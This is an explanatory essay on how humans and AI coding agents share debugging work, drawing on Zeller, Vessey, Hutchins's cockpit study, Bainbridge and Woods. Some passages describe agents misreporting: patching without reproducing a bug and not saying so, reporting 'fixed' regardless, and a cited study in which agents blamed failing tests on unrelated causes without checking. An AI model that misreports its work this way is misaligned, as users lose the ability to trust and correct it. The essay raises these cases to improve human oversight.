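# Where the cognitive work happens when a human and an AI debug together

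## How debugging works and what an AI can take over

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. For most of the history of computing, programmers used tools that showed what a program was doing, but did the thinking themselves. Programmers now also debug with large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code. These models can read a program and suggest what is wrong with it, and in many set-ups they can also run it.

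Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an AI that an order for two mugs at £12 each and a teapot at £30 comes to £42, when it should come to £54. The AI replies that the program adds up the prices and ignores the quantities. That fits, since 12 + 30 is 42. Someone then pauses the program just before the sum and finds that the mugs have a quantity of 1. They change the 1 to a 2, resume the program, and get £54. So the sum handles quantities correctly, and the AI was wrong. The shopping cart had merged two identical mugs into one line without increasing the quantity.

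The shopkeeper noticed the problem and knew the right answer. The AI's guess was wrong, but it led somebody to check the quantities. Whoever paused the program made the observation that showed what was wrong, and in the story that could have been either the shopkeeper or the AI. If it was the AI, the shopkeeper may have seen only a message reporting that the bug was fixed.

### The debugging cycle

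Ko points out in *Debugging* that people use "bug" loosely, for bad code, for the bad values that code produces, and for the trouble that follows. A *failure* is behaviour that breaks the program's requirements, such as £42 on the invoice. A *fault*, as programmers use the word when they talk about locating one, is the wrong code, here the lines in the cart that lose the count. The fault produces a bad program state, the quantity of 1, which leads to the failure. Terminology varies a lot. Ko calls the wrong code a defect and uses "fault" for the bad state, while *How Failures Come to Be*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Why Programs Fail*, calls the bad state an infection.

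Wrong code can put a program into a bad state without anyone noticing. Ko imagines a program that should count from 1 to 10 but starts at 0. It also skips printing its first number, so the output looks fine.

Debugging works backwards along this chain, roughly as follows.

1. Notice a failure.
2. Reproduce it, which means finding an input that makes it happen on demand. Ko recommends then shrinking the input to the smallest one that still fails. Two mugs and no teapot would do.
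3. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
4. Predict what should happen if the hypothesis is right. If the sum ignores quantities, changing a quantity should leave the total alone.
5. Run the program and observe.
6. Locate the fault, usually after several rounds of steps 3 to 5.
7. Repair it.
8. Confirm that the failure has gone and that the repair broke nothing else.

When a program crashes, it often prints a *stack trace*, a list of the function calls in progress at that moment, which gives the programmer a place to start. The shopkeeper has no stack trace because nothing crashed. For the last step, programmers rely on *regression tests*, checks they rerun after every change to catch anything that has stopped working. Saarland University's teaching slides on fixing defects recommend regression tests and code review, and advise programmers not to attempt a repair until they have a theory of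 how the failure happened. Ko cites a study of open-source operating systems in which 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never read the files they changed.

The middle of the cycle is the scientific method on a small scale, and Zeller describes it that way in *Scientific Debugging*, a later chapter of *Why Programs Fail*. In Zeller's example, a program that should sort its inputs prints 0 and 11 when given 11 and 14. Zeller first confirms that the zero is in the program's memory and isn't an artefact of printing. Zeller next tests the hypothesis that the data are still correct when the sorting function starts, and finds that the function receives three numbers (11, 14 and a stray 0) and a size of 3. Setting the size to 2 with a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting or changing its values, makes the output correct. Finally, Zeller traces the 3 to a line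 that passes a count one too large and corrects that line, and the failure disappears.

The size of 3 looked odd, but only changing it and seeing the failure disappear showed that it was the cause. Zeller reserves "diagnosis" for a theory that, like this one, explains the earlier observations and predicts new ones. Even then, the program may contain other faults.

Zeller also sorts ways of reasoning about programs by how many runs they need. Deduction from the code needs none, observation needs one, induction needs several, and experimentation needs several that the investigator controls. A language model that has the code can do the deduction without running anything, but the other three require a person or a tool to run the program.

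### How programmers actually do it

In practice, debugging is messier than Zeller's advice. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 professional programmers thinking aloud as they debugged a sales-report program written in COBOL, a business programming language. Vessey had removed a line that reset a flag, so the report repeated numbers it should have printed once. The programmers had the code, some input data, and both the correct and incorrect output.

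Nine of them stated a total of 19 hypotheses, and only one person ever named the flag. Experts' first guesses were no better than novices', but according to Vessey, experts were less attached to their guesses, so they could still take in information that pointed to other explanations. Four novices settled on an explanation early and were so sure of it that they failed either to understand the program or to evaluate their own correction. Two of the four kept making changes in the hope of getting the program to work, and relied on the researcher to tell them whether it did.

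The expert–novice contrast deserves some caution because Vessey sorted the programmers into the two groups afterward, based on how much they jumped around in the task in the same recordings. Part of the difference between the groups therefore comes from how they were sorted. The study still holds up well as a description of how debugging goes wrong. Those two novices had left one step of the cycle, judging the result, to someone else. An AI that proposes fix after fix and waits to hear which one works leaves that same step to its user.

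Developers can struggle to guess the cause of a bug without help. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza had 20 graduate students, many of them working developers, debug three short web programs. Participants first saw the bug report and the running program, then the source code without being able to run it, and finally had both and could edit the code. Without any aid, 3 of their 27 initial hypotheses were correct, rising to 15 of 38 by the end. The median participant came up with just two hypotheses per bug.

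In some tasks participants also received either two possible fault locations or two possible explanations with instructions for testing them. In each pair, the first was wrong and the second was right. The locations made no detectable difference. The explanations made participants "six times more likely" to fix the bug, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model that adjusts for experience and task. The difference in the raw counts is smaller, with 16 successes in 20 attempts with explanations, 13 with locations and 11 with neither.

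Students who know a language reasonably well struggle to find the line with the bug, but can usually fix it once they do. Pointing at the right place didn't help here because the programs were at most 45 lines long, so there was little to search. The bugs also came from misusing other people's code libraries, so someone could look at the right line and still not see what was wrong with it.

Language models produce explanations more easily than anything else, so supplying them looks like the natural way for an AI to contribute. The experiment doesn't show how much this would help, because its participants could count on one explanation in two being correct, and people debugging with an AI have no such guarantee. In Vessey's terms, the danger is that the human will commit to the AI's first guess instead of their own.

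### Who decides what counts as correct

Debugging works only if someone can tell right output from wrong. Software testers call whatever makes that judgment a *test oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a function D that takes a record of what someone did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. D can be partial, meaning it gives no verdict on some records. They compare D with a hypothetical oracle, G, that is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every record a, so that it never accepts bad behaviour, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects good behaviour.

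A test that checks only whether the invoice program finishes without crashing is complete, because a correct run never crashes, but it is far from sound, because it also accepts the incorrect £42. A better oracle might come from a written specification or an earlier version of the program, but often neither exists. Barr and colleagues observe that the last resort is then a human with expectations and background knowledge that nobody wrote down. The shopkeeper's expectation of £54 is an oracle of this kind.

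An older attempt to share debugging between people and machines ran into this problem. In algorithmic debugging, which Shapiro devised in 1982, a tool runs the search and a human answers its questions. Zeller walks through a session on another broken sorting program. The human answers that sorting 2, 1, 3 should not give 3, 1, 2, and that sorting 1, 3 should not give 3, 1. Sorting 3 alone should give 3, but inserting 1 into a list containing 3 should not give 3, 1. These answers locate the fault in the insertion function without the human having to form a hypothesis or even read the code.

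It didn't catch on for real software. Zeller attributes this partly to real programs generating far too much to judge by hand ("Are these 4 megabytes of executable code correct?") and partly to programmers preferring to direct the debugging themselves. A language model makes the process less rigid because the human can ask questions too, but it still needs information about what the shopkeeper wants the program to do.

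An AI can also write tests, which then act as an oracle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on what research into AI coding tools neglects, that if the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user also has to check whether they capture the intent. If the AI wrote the test on the assumption that the cart should hold one of each item, the test would check for one mug and the broken program would pass.

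### Three levels of access

An AI has *execution access* if it can run the program, its tests or other commands and read the results itself. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. How much of the cycle the AI can take over depends heavily on which of three arrangements the pair uses.

With *chat only*, the human runs everything, and the AI sees only what the human types or pastes. In SE Radio's *Mark Williamson on AI-Assisted Debugging*, an interview with the technical head of a company that makes debuggers, the host describes copying error messages into an assistant and asking for the likely cause. The AI can suggest hypotheses, predictions and repairs, but it cannot run the program to check them.

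Under *supervised execution*, the agent runs the commands, so it can now repeat the whole middle of the cycle alone. A human who watches the output as it arrives still sees the same error logs and printed values as the agent.

*Delegated execution* means that the agent works alone for a long stretch and the human learns what happened mainly from its report. The log may still exist, but the human would have to look for it.

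These levels describe sessions better than products, and one afternoon's debugging can include all three. A chatbot window with no connection to the user's project is chat only. Command-line agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can operate at either execution level, because the user can require approval before they run a command or let them work unattended.

Not every system described as an "agent" runs programs, either. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) presents CogniGent, in which one AI agent proposes causes for a reported bug, others investigate, and another weighs the evidence. On 591 bug reports, it ranked the faulty code higher than six earlier techniques did. For a report about a database that failed to delete a temporary backup, CogniGent ranked the responsible function first, while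 simple text matching ranked it 87th. But its tools only retrieve code and follow calls from one function to another. Testing a hypothesis in this paper therefore means reading more code, which is deduction with zero runs in Zeller's scheme. An AI can evidently do much of the work of locating a bug this way, but it can't find out what quantity the cart holds when the program reaches the sum.

An AI can also help without any access to the program. Zeller retells a story about a university computing centre where students had to explain their bug to a teddy bear near the help desk before they could speak to a human. Stating a problem makes people rethink their assumptions, and Williamson suggests that an AI can play the bear's part and add some engineering expertise. The AI can therefore help before it has answered, if the programmer spots the fault while typing the question.

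### Two meanings of "grounding"

Williamson also says that language models need to be "grounded in some sort of truth about the system", so that something keeps correcting them when they start making things up. This is one of two quite different things that writers on AI call grounding.

*Grounding a claim* means tying a statement about the program to an observation that would probably have come out differently if the statement were false. Rerunning the shopkeeper's order and getting £42 again doesn't ground the AI's explanation, because a forgetful cart would also give £42. Changing the quantity to 2 would test the explanation. It also helps to separate observations from interpretations. The notes for *CSE 15L, Spring 2010*, a UC San Diego programming course, classify "The program printed 42" as an observation and "The program worked" as an interpretation.

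*Common ground* is what two parties know and know that they share. Wang and colleagues use this idea, citing Clark and Brennan (1991), to describe how a human and an agent build a shared understanding of a task. In the same discussion, they describe developers' conversations as grounded in code, error logs and documentation. This sense of "grounded" is much closer to Williamson's.

Having common ground and grounding a claim in evidence don't always occur together. If the shopkeeper accepts the AI's first explanation, which is false, they have common ground, and the conversation can go very smoothly even though neither has checked anything. If an agent checks the quantity, repairs the cart and reports only that the total is now correct, it has grounded its claim about the cause, but the cause never becomes common ground.

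So the answer to "who found the bug?" can be more than one name. In the distributed cognition view, the thinking runs across the people, the tools and the records they use, and the pair found it together. But a person or a tool still carried out each step, so for any given session we can ask who did which part of the cycle and who grounded the claims that the other relied on. What human oversight requires depends on the answers. For example, a shopkeeper who changed the quantity and watched the total move has seen evidence that the fix works, while one who only read that it was fixed is relying on that claim.

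## Distributed cognition and joint cognitive systems applied to debugging

Researchers treated people and their equipment as single thinking systems for decades before anyone debugged with a language model. They mostly studied aircraft, ships and power stations, in two traditions. Researchers in *distributed cognition* trace how information moves between people and things and changes form on the way. Researchers in *cognitive systems engineering*, where the term *joint cognitive system* comes from, ask whether people and machines together can keep a situation under control. The two traditions overlap considerably, but they can lead to different explanations of the same failed repair.

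### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Distributed cognition comes mainly from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) studies navigation on the bridge of a ship, but his short paper about airliners, *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, is an easier introduction. It examines where the remembering happens in a job that crews do on almost every landing.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft comes too close to a stall, where the wing no longer holds it up. The crew can't extend everything early, because the air strains the flaps at high speed. They must therefore make each change close to the right speed, which depends on how much the aircraft weighs that day.

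On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, one pilot flies and the other handles the radio, the checklists and most of the preparation. The information they need goes through several forms.

| Form | How it comes about | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight readout | An instrument continuously computes the aircraft's weight, say 121,600 pounds | An up-to-date number |
| Speed card | The pilot not flying opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds and props it where both can see it | The weight and its speeds together, for the whole approach |
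| Spoken numbers | The pilot not flying reads the speeds aloud and the other repeats them | Gone at once, but they leave the eyes free |
| Speed bugs | Each pilot slides small markers around the rim of an airspeed dial, to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots | They stay put until somebody moves them |
| Needle near a bug | The aircraft slows and the needle swings towards a marker | A glance replaces reading and comparing numbers |
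| Flap call and handle | The pilot flying names the next setting and the other moves the handle to the matching label | The word becomes a wing shape |

Each row is a *representational state*, meaning information in a particular form and place. The crew set the bugs 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they have time, and use them later, when they are busy.

The weight and the speeds are on the same card, so a pilot who picks the right weight also gets the right speeds without anyone calculating them. Nobody has to recall 227 either, because the bugs let the crew see whether two things are close together instead of remembering a number, reading the dial and comparing them. Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because the pilots' memories work no better with them than without. Pilots have also found a use for the bugs that the engineers never planned. The orange bug that marks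 the target speed is about ten knots wide at its base, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target.

Having several copies of the same information also makes checking easy. The card usually sits a few inches below the weight readout, each pilot can see the other's dial, and repeating the numbers aloud exposes a mishearing. But these checks only compare copies with one another, so if the weight readout were wrong, the card, the spoken numbers and both dials would still agree. An AI's mistaken explanation can likewise appear in the chat, a code comment, a test name and the change summary, even though none of these copies comes from observing the program.

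Hutchins based the account, which he calls "somewhat stylized", on an airline's operations manual and his experience as a pilot and observer on more than 100 flights. It is good evidence of how the procedure works when crews follow it, but provides little evidence of how often the procedure breaks down. A later critique, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that this kind of analysis improves on studying pilots one at a time but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

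### From the cockpit to two programmers

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, turn the cockpit analysis into a general programme. They count whatever plays a working part in a thinking process as part of that process, even if it is outside anyone's head. They also insist that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, not a special kind that only some groups have.

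Distributed cognition theory describes cognition as spread across people, between people and the material around them, and through time. The shop with the £42 invoice is an example of all three. The shopkeeper and the AI each know part of what happened. The £54 the shopkeeper remembers is useful only when compared with the number on the screen. And if a test someone wrote for the cart last spring fails today, that person is contributing to the debugging without knowing it.

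Hollan and colleagues also show what can go wrong when designers don't know what a representation is used for. In newer cockpits, a moving digital tape replaced the round airspeed dial. The tape still showed the speed, but pilots had rarely thought of speed as a number. They had used positions on the dial, which the tape removed. Boeing eventually brought back the old dial in the 737-700, as a picture on a screen.

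Coding tools that replace scrolling output with a summary run the same risk. The output is officially there to report results, but someone watching it may also notice that a test took forty seconds when it usually takes two, or that a familiar warning has disappeared. A summary can unintentionally leave out these details.

Flor and Hutchins applied distributed cognition to software as early as 1991. They recorded what two programmers said and did while changing an existing program together, in what Sharp and Robinson call the most widely cited application of the theory to software development. Flor and Hutchins treated the pair as one system and looked for what it could do better than a lone programmer. The pair shared a memory of plans they had dropped, so either could bring one back. They also searched more widely for plans, because two people have different experience, see different information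 and play different roles. When their plans conflict, they have to argue it out, which makes it less likely that they will adopt a bad one.

The study observed one pair and nobody working alone, so it describes how two people can help each other but doesn't measure how much they do. It also suggests some things to look for when one of the two is an AI. Vessey's overconfident novices lacked a partner with a rival plan. An AI can be that partner only if it produces a rival plan instead of going along with whatever the user proposes. In a chat-only session, it also can't contribute a different view of the running program.

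Tools can be active in such a system too. In *Using Distributed Cognition Theory to Analyze Collaborative Computer Science Learning*, Deitrick, Shapiro and colleagues followed two boys programming a melody at a summer camp. The software required a pitch and a duration for every note, which led the boys to recognise a gap in their knowledge. A compiler that rejects a program, or an agent that asks which cart the user means, can help an adult recognise a gap in the same way.

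Researchers still have to decide where to draw the boundary of the system. Socha and Sutanto watched pairs of programmers in a software organisation and found that they spent 20% of their pairing time dealing with people outside the pair, which the organisation encouraged. A study of only the two programmers would miss those exchanges. Similarly, a log of one person's chat with an AI would miss a question that person had just asked a colleague about how the warehouse uses the cart.

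### What it means for a pair to be in control

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out cognitive systems engineering in 1983. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter traces the field to the spread of computers through places like nuclear power stations, and to failures such as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*, defines a cognitive system as one that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in a review of the book, Bade 2008, *Cognitive systems*). "Anti-entropic" here means keeping things in order when they would otherwise drift into disorder. Baxter puts the definition more simply, saying that a cognitive system can control what it does. A person alone is a cognitive system, while a person using a tool is a joint cognitive system, as are two people working together.

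Controlling a process means keeping it on course when something disturbs it, which requires feedback and a model of the process good enough to predict an action's effects. Hollnagel distinguishes four degrees of control: *scrambled*, where the next action is close to random; *opportunistic*, where people react to whatever stands out; *tactical*, where they follow a known procedure; and *strategic*, where they look further ahead. The two novices in Vessey's study who kept changing the code in the hope that something would work were at the scrambled end of this range.

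A user may paste an error message, apply the sensible fix the AI proposes, and get a new error. After ten rounds, every reply may have been a reasonable answer to the message before it, yet neither the user nor the AI knows what is wrong with the program. Grading the AI on its answers and the user on their questions could give both good marks, which is why the pair should be judged as a unit. Hollnagel and Woods speak of "co-agency" because what matters is what the human and the machine do to the process together, and their exchanges are only part of that.

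They also distinguish two roles for a machine. An amplifier extends what the operator can do and see. An interpreter handles all the communication between the operator and the process, so the operator ends up knowing little beyond the machine's account. In a passage that Bade quotes, they warn that the operator may be left with "representation-dependent shallow knowledge", and that the more sophisticated a machine is, the more likely people are to use it as an interpreter. A debugger that pauses the program and displays the cart is an amplifier. A coding agent that works alone for an hour and then reports is an interpreter if the user reads only the report, but it can be an amplifier if the user looks at the output.

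### Why sharing out the tasks isn't enough

An obvious way to divide work between a human and an AI is to give each the tasks it does best. The AI can read code quickly and run tests all day, while the shopkeeper knows what a teapot costs. Engineers call a table of what each does best a Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who drew one up in 1951.

Hollnagel and Woods object that a Fitts list works only if the job can be divided into independent tasks. Debugging mostly can't be divided this way, because what to observe depends on the current hypothesis, and judging a repair depends on understanding the cause. If the AI takes over observation, judging the repair becomes a different and harder task for the shopkeeper, who doesn't know what the AI saw.

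In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagines a computer consultant whose builders care only that its answers are usually right. The machine asks for data and offers a solution, and the human's two jobs are to gather the data and filter out bad answers. Woods was writing about the expert systems of the time, but this is also a fair description of someone pasting error messages into a chatbot and trying out the fixes.

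The user who filters the machine's solutions is responsible for the outcome and can in principle reject them, but often has no good basis for doing so. Woods calls this a double bind of responsibility and authority, and expects such users to end up rejecting everything or accepting everything. An engineer he quotes describes a circuit layout program that completed everything except five wires. The human designer had to finish the job but didn't know why the program had put anything where it had, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning. A developer who takes over a nearly working patch from an agent can face the same problem.

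Woods suggests modelling the filter with two quantities: how well the person can tell right answers from wrong ones, and how much evidence they want before accepting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of an AI's 100 proposed fixes are right, and that the user accepts 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The user then accepts 72 right fixes and 10 wrong ones. Accepting everything would have given 80 right and 20 wrong, so the user's filtering halves the number of wrong fixes but also loses 8 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong fix does.

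Woods proposes instead that the person treat the machine's output as testimony and weigh it along with other evidence. Woods reports analyses in which the value of an automatic detector's output fell rapidly once the detector was biased for or against some event, even if it was sensitive on its own. An agent that reported "fixed" after every attempt would be the extreme case, since its report would carry no information about whether the bug was fixed.

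The best evidence in Woods's article is Alty and Coombs's study of university computer users who went to human advisers for help. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control, and each stepped outside their own field to work out what the problem was. A chat assistant behaves much like the adviser in the unsatisfactory sessions when a user pastes in an error and asks for a fix.

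*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation changes the person's share of the work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which may be an arbitrary collection. In chemical plants and similar settings, the operator was usually left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both tasks harder.

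Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, and an operator who has only been watching doesn't have it when the alarm sounds. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but as Bainbridge remarks, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's commands one after another can easily do so without noticing what the commands are.

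If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

Not all of this carries over to debugging. A chemical plant keeps running while the operator thinks, but a programmer can usually stop, rerun the failing order and undo the last change, so the emergency take-over matters mainly when a live service has gone down. The argument about skill carries over better. Bainbridge holds that working knowledge of a system develops only through using it and seeing the results, and a programmer who hands every cart bug to an agent does little of either. However, this argument comes from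 process control, and it would take experiments to find out how much skill programmers lose.

Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, attribute much of the trouble to the way people who design work systems tend to treat humans as components. They trace this view back to La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* (1747) and beyond. They are writing about work systems in general, but their criticism applies rather well to the phrase "human in the loop", which gives the human a place in the system without specifying what they would need in order to do anything useful there.

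### Common ground and team players

Sharing control requires conversation, which can fail in its own ways. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Until then, the first person doesn't know whether the other missed it or misunderstood it. The two can move on when both believe they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes", a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

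Evidence that a listener has understood can be a nod or an "uh huh", unbroken attention, or a next turn that makes sense as a reply. Typed chat removes most of the nods and all of the eye contact, so people must rely almost entirely on whether the reply makes sense. Language models are extremely good at producing sensible replies. If a user types that "the cart thing" is broken again and receives a fluent paragraph about cart totals, that reply would normally be excellent evidence of understanding, but the user may have meant the cart's delivery charge.

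The evidence in the other direction is even weaker. If the user answers a long report with "great, now do the shipping page", that is a relevant next turn and looks like acceptance of everything in the report, even though the user may have read only the first line.

According to Clark and Brennan, people also try to limit their combined effort. Speakers often say something rough and let the listener help to fix it, because fixing it takes little work. In one of their examples, a listener misses the end of a question and asks "have a car?", and the speaker says "yeah". This works less well with an agent working alone, which may spend an hour on the wrong reading of a vague request before the user sees anything to correct. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, adds that people ask for less evidence of understanding when less depends on it, and that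 the medium limits what evidence they can exchange. A long delegated task combines high stakes with a medium that carries little such evidence, which is a good reason to have the agent state its reading of the request before it starts.

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) build on this account of common ground. They hold that people who work together must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and that they need a "Basic Compact". This is a usually unspoken commitment to pursue the shared goal, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and signal before dropping out.

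They thought that no automation available or foreseeable in 2004 could fully enter into such a compact. Some of their reasons are now out of date. They complained that few machines could interpret a teammate's signals, but a coding agent can take a correction in ordinary English halfway through a task. The commitment to signal before dropping out is still hard to meet. An agent that fails to reproduce a bug and writes a plausible patch anyway has in effect stopped debugging, and unless it reports the failure, the user will think it carried on.

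Klein and colleagues are especially worried about automation that hides problems by compensating for them. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. When it reaches its limit, the crew take over late and unprepared. Bainbridge raises the same concern about process plants and concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The software equivalent is a fix that catches an error and continues with a default value. For example, a fix like this might stop an invoice page from crashing when prices are missing, but nobody finds out about the missing prices until the accounts don't add up.

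In one of their examples, from an army exercise, someone entered a critical event on a large shared display. The brigade commander then phoned a staff member to make sure they had seen it, because the display didn't show who had noticed what. An agent's log has much the same problem. It may record everything, but neither the human nor the agent can tell from it what the other has taken in.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduce the requirements to observability and directability. Users need to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a reason to. Klein and colleagues point out a trade-off, since a machine that adapts more to its user also becomes harder to predict.

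### One failed repair, two diagnoses

Suppose the shopkeeper leaves a coding agent to fix the £42 invoice alone. The agent reruns the order, prints the cart and sees that the quantity of mugs is 1. It then changes the invoice code to count items from the customer's original clicks instead of from the cart. The total comes to £54, the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the invoice. The shopkeeper sees £54 and accepts the change. But the warehouse packs from the cart, which still lists one mug, so it sends only one.

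An analyst of distributed cognition would trace the quantity. It began as two clicks, became a 1 in the cart and appeared as a 1 in the agent's log, but the report contained only the total. The agent had the quantity and the shopkeeper knew that the warehouse packs from the cart, but neither had both facts. The natural remedy is a better representation. If the report had shown the cart before and after the repair, the shopkeeper could easily have seen the 1 beside the mugs.

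A cognitive systems engineer would first identify what the pair needed to control, which was whether customers got what they ordered and paid the right price. The pair monitored only the total. They had no feedback from the warehouse until a customer complained, and by the time the shopkeeper got involved, the only options were to accept or reject the repair. This points to different remedies, such as a test that compares the packing list with the order, or a pause before the repair in which the agent states where it intends to change the code and the shopkeeper can direct it to a different part.

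Either set of remedies might have saved the second mug, but small changes to the story show how they differ. If the report had displayed the quantity, but the agent had already put its change live and the warehouse had packed the afternoon's orders, better reporting wouldn't have helped. The shopkeeper would have had the information in a readable form but no chance to act on it.

Suppose instead that the shopkeeper skipped lunch, approved every command, and could stop the agent at any moment, while the quantity appeared in raw program notation on line 212 of the output. The shopkeeper was formally in control throughout, but following the quantity shows why that control was of so little use. The quantity never appeared in a form the shopkeeper could read.

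A good analyst from either tradition would probably reach both answers eventually. Christoffersen and Woods ask for observability as well as directability, and *How a cockpit forgets speeds* treats Hutchins's paper as a study of a joint cognitive system. The traditions differ mostly in where analysts look first, which matters when they stop at the first remedy they find.

### Objections

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the idea that thinking extends into tools. They argue that a close causal connection to a process doesn't make something part of that process. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion happens only in the strip. Similarly, a pilot might depend on a speed bug from moment to moment while all the remembering happens in the pilot.

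This objection has some basis in what Hollan and colleagues write. They call causal coupling "an essential fact of cognition" and say that work materials sometimes become elements of the cognitive system itself. But they also set the system's boundary by what each element does in the process. A speed bug, for example, holds a value until the crew need it. Hutchins assumes even less. He takes the questions that psychologists ask about a person, such as how information is stored and transformed, and asks them about a cockpit, where an observer can answer many of them by watching.

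Adams and Aizawa could accept every row of the cockpit table and reject only the word "cognition". The word makes little difference to finding out where a debugging session went wrong, but it matters more when someone credits the pair with knowledge. We could fairly say, in Hutchins's sense, that the shopkeeper and the agent, as a system, had the information that the quantity was 1. But the shopkeeper, who was deciding whether to accept the repair, didn't know it.

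Another difficulty is that a language model is not clearly an instrument or a crew member. A speed bug stays where the pilot put it, but a language model that summarizes a log produces new text, which may not match the log. That makes it more like the pilot who reads out the card, except that the other pilot can look at the same card, while the person debugging may see only the summary.

Cognitive systems engineers have less trouble here because their definition never required a human. Woods was already calling expert systems "artificial cognitive systems" in 1985. A coding agent that sees a test fail and tries something else fits the 2005 definition, at least within the session, because it is modifying its behaviour on the basis of experience. A model that answers a single question without running anything is a much weaker candidate. So the same model can count as a second agent in one session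 and as something closer to a reference book in another. Even when it counts as an agent, it may not be able to keep the commitments that Klein and colleagues expect of a teammate.

The most important practical objection is that talking about systems excuses people from responsibility. If the pair missed the bug, perhaps neither member is responsible. Hollnagel invites this worry by denying, in a 1983 conference paper, that "human error" refers to anything observable. Bade, who later came to admire Hollnagel's work, recalls scoffing at this claim on first reading.

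But looking at the whole system can also make responsibility easier to see. Someone who looked only at the shopkeeper would record that he or she approved a bad repair. Woods would point out that the shopkeeper had responsibility without the means to exercise it, and that somebody chose that arrangement. The legal duties of each are a separate matter.

A system view can also specify who does what. In the cockpit Hutchins describes, each pilot has named duties. One calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle, and before landing each confirms aloud that the speed bugs on their own side are set and cross-checked. By contrast, nobody in the shop had the job of checking the cart.

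## How to tell which party ties a claim to the program's behaviour

It is better to examine each claim in a session separately. An agent's final message might tell the shopkeeper that the invoice now charges for both mugs and that the change breaks nothing else. The agent may have checked the first claim and assumed the second, and asking who checked "the repair" would hide this difference.

### Six questions to ask about a claim

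This procedure is original to this reference. It takes from Hutchins the practice of following information from one form to the next, from Zeller the idea that a hypothesis determines what is worth observing, and from Hollnagel and Woods the concern with feedback. Nobody has tested whether two people applying it to the same session would agree.

For each statement that someone later relied on, ask:

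1. *Who asserted it?* If the shopkeeper repeats an agent's claim to a customer, the agent is still the source.
2. *Which observation supports it?* Often there isn't one, or it would have looked the same either way.
3. *Who chose that observation?* Whoever picks the input and the settings also decides which errors can show up.
4. *Who made it?* This is the party that ran the program and had the output first-hand.
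5. *Who interpreted it?* Somebody has to decide that the output means what the claim needs it to mean.
6. *Who would have noticed if the claim had been false, and when?* "A customer, next month" is a possible answer, and so is "nobody".

A party ties a claim to the program's behaviour if it made and interpreted an observation that could have counted against the claim. If the human ran the program and the AI interpreted the pasted output, they did this together.

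A test's output may need interpreting, which is easy to overlook. An *assertion* is a line that makes the test fail unless some condition holds, so it builds the judgement into the test. A line that only prints a value leaves that judgement to whoever reads the output. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines test files that language models wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects that scores each fix with tests the agent can't see. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files and solved the problem, the files contained on average about 20 lines that printed values and 5 assertions. Much of the judging therefore happened when the model read the output. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in only 2.4% of its attempts and still solved 71.8% of the problems. An agent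 that writes no test files may still check its work by running the project's existing tests or a one-off command.

An agent can also observe a failure and then blame it on something else without checking. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages. In 367 stages, the agent's last test of its own work failed. In 321 of those, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated to its change or older than it, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321. A human who reads only the agent's summary may get the explanation without seeing the failure.

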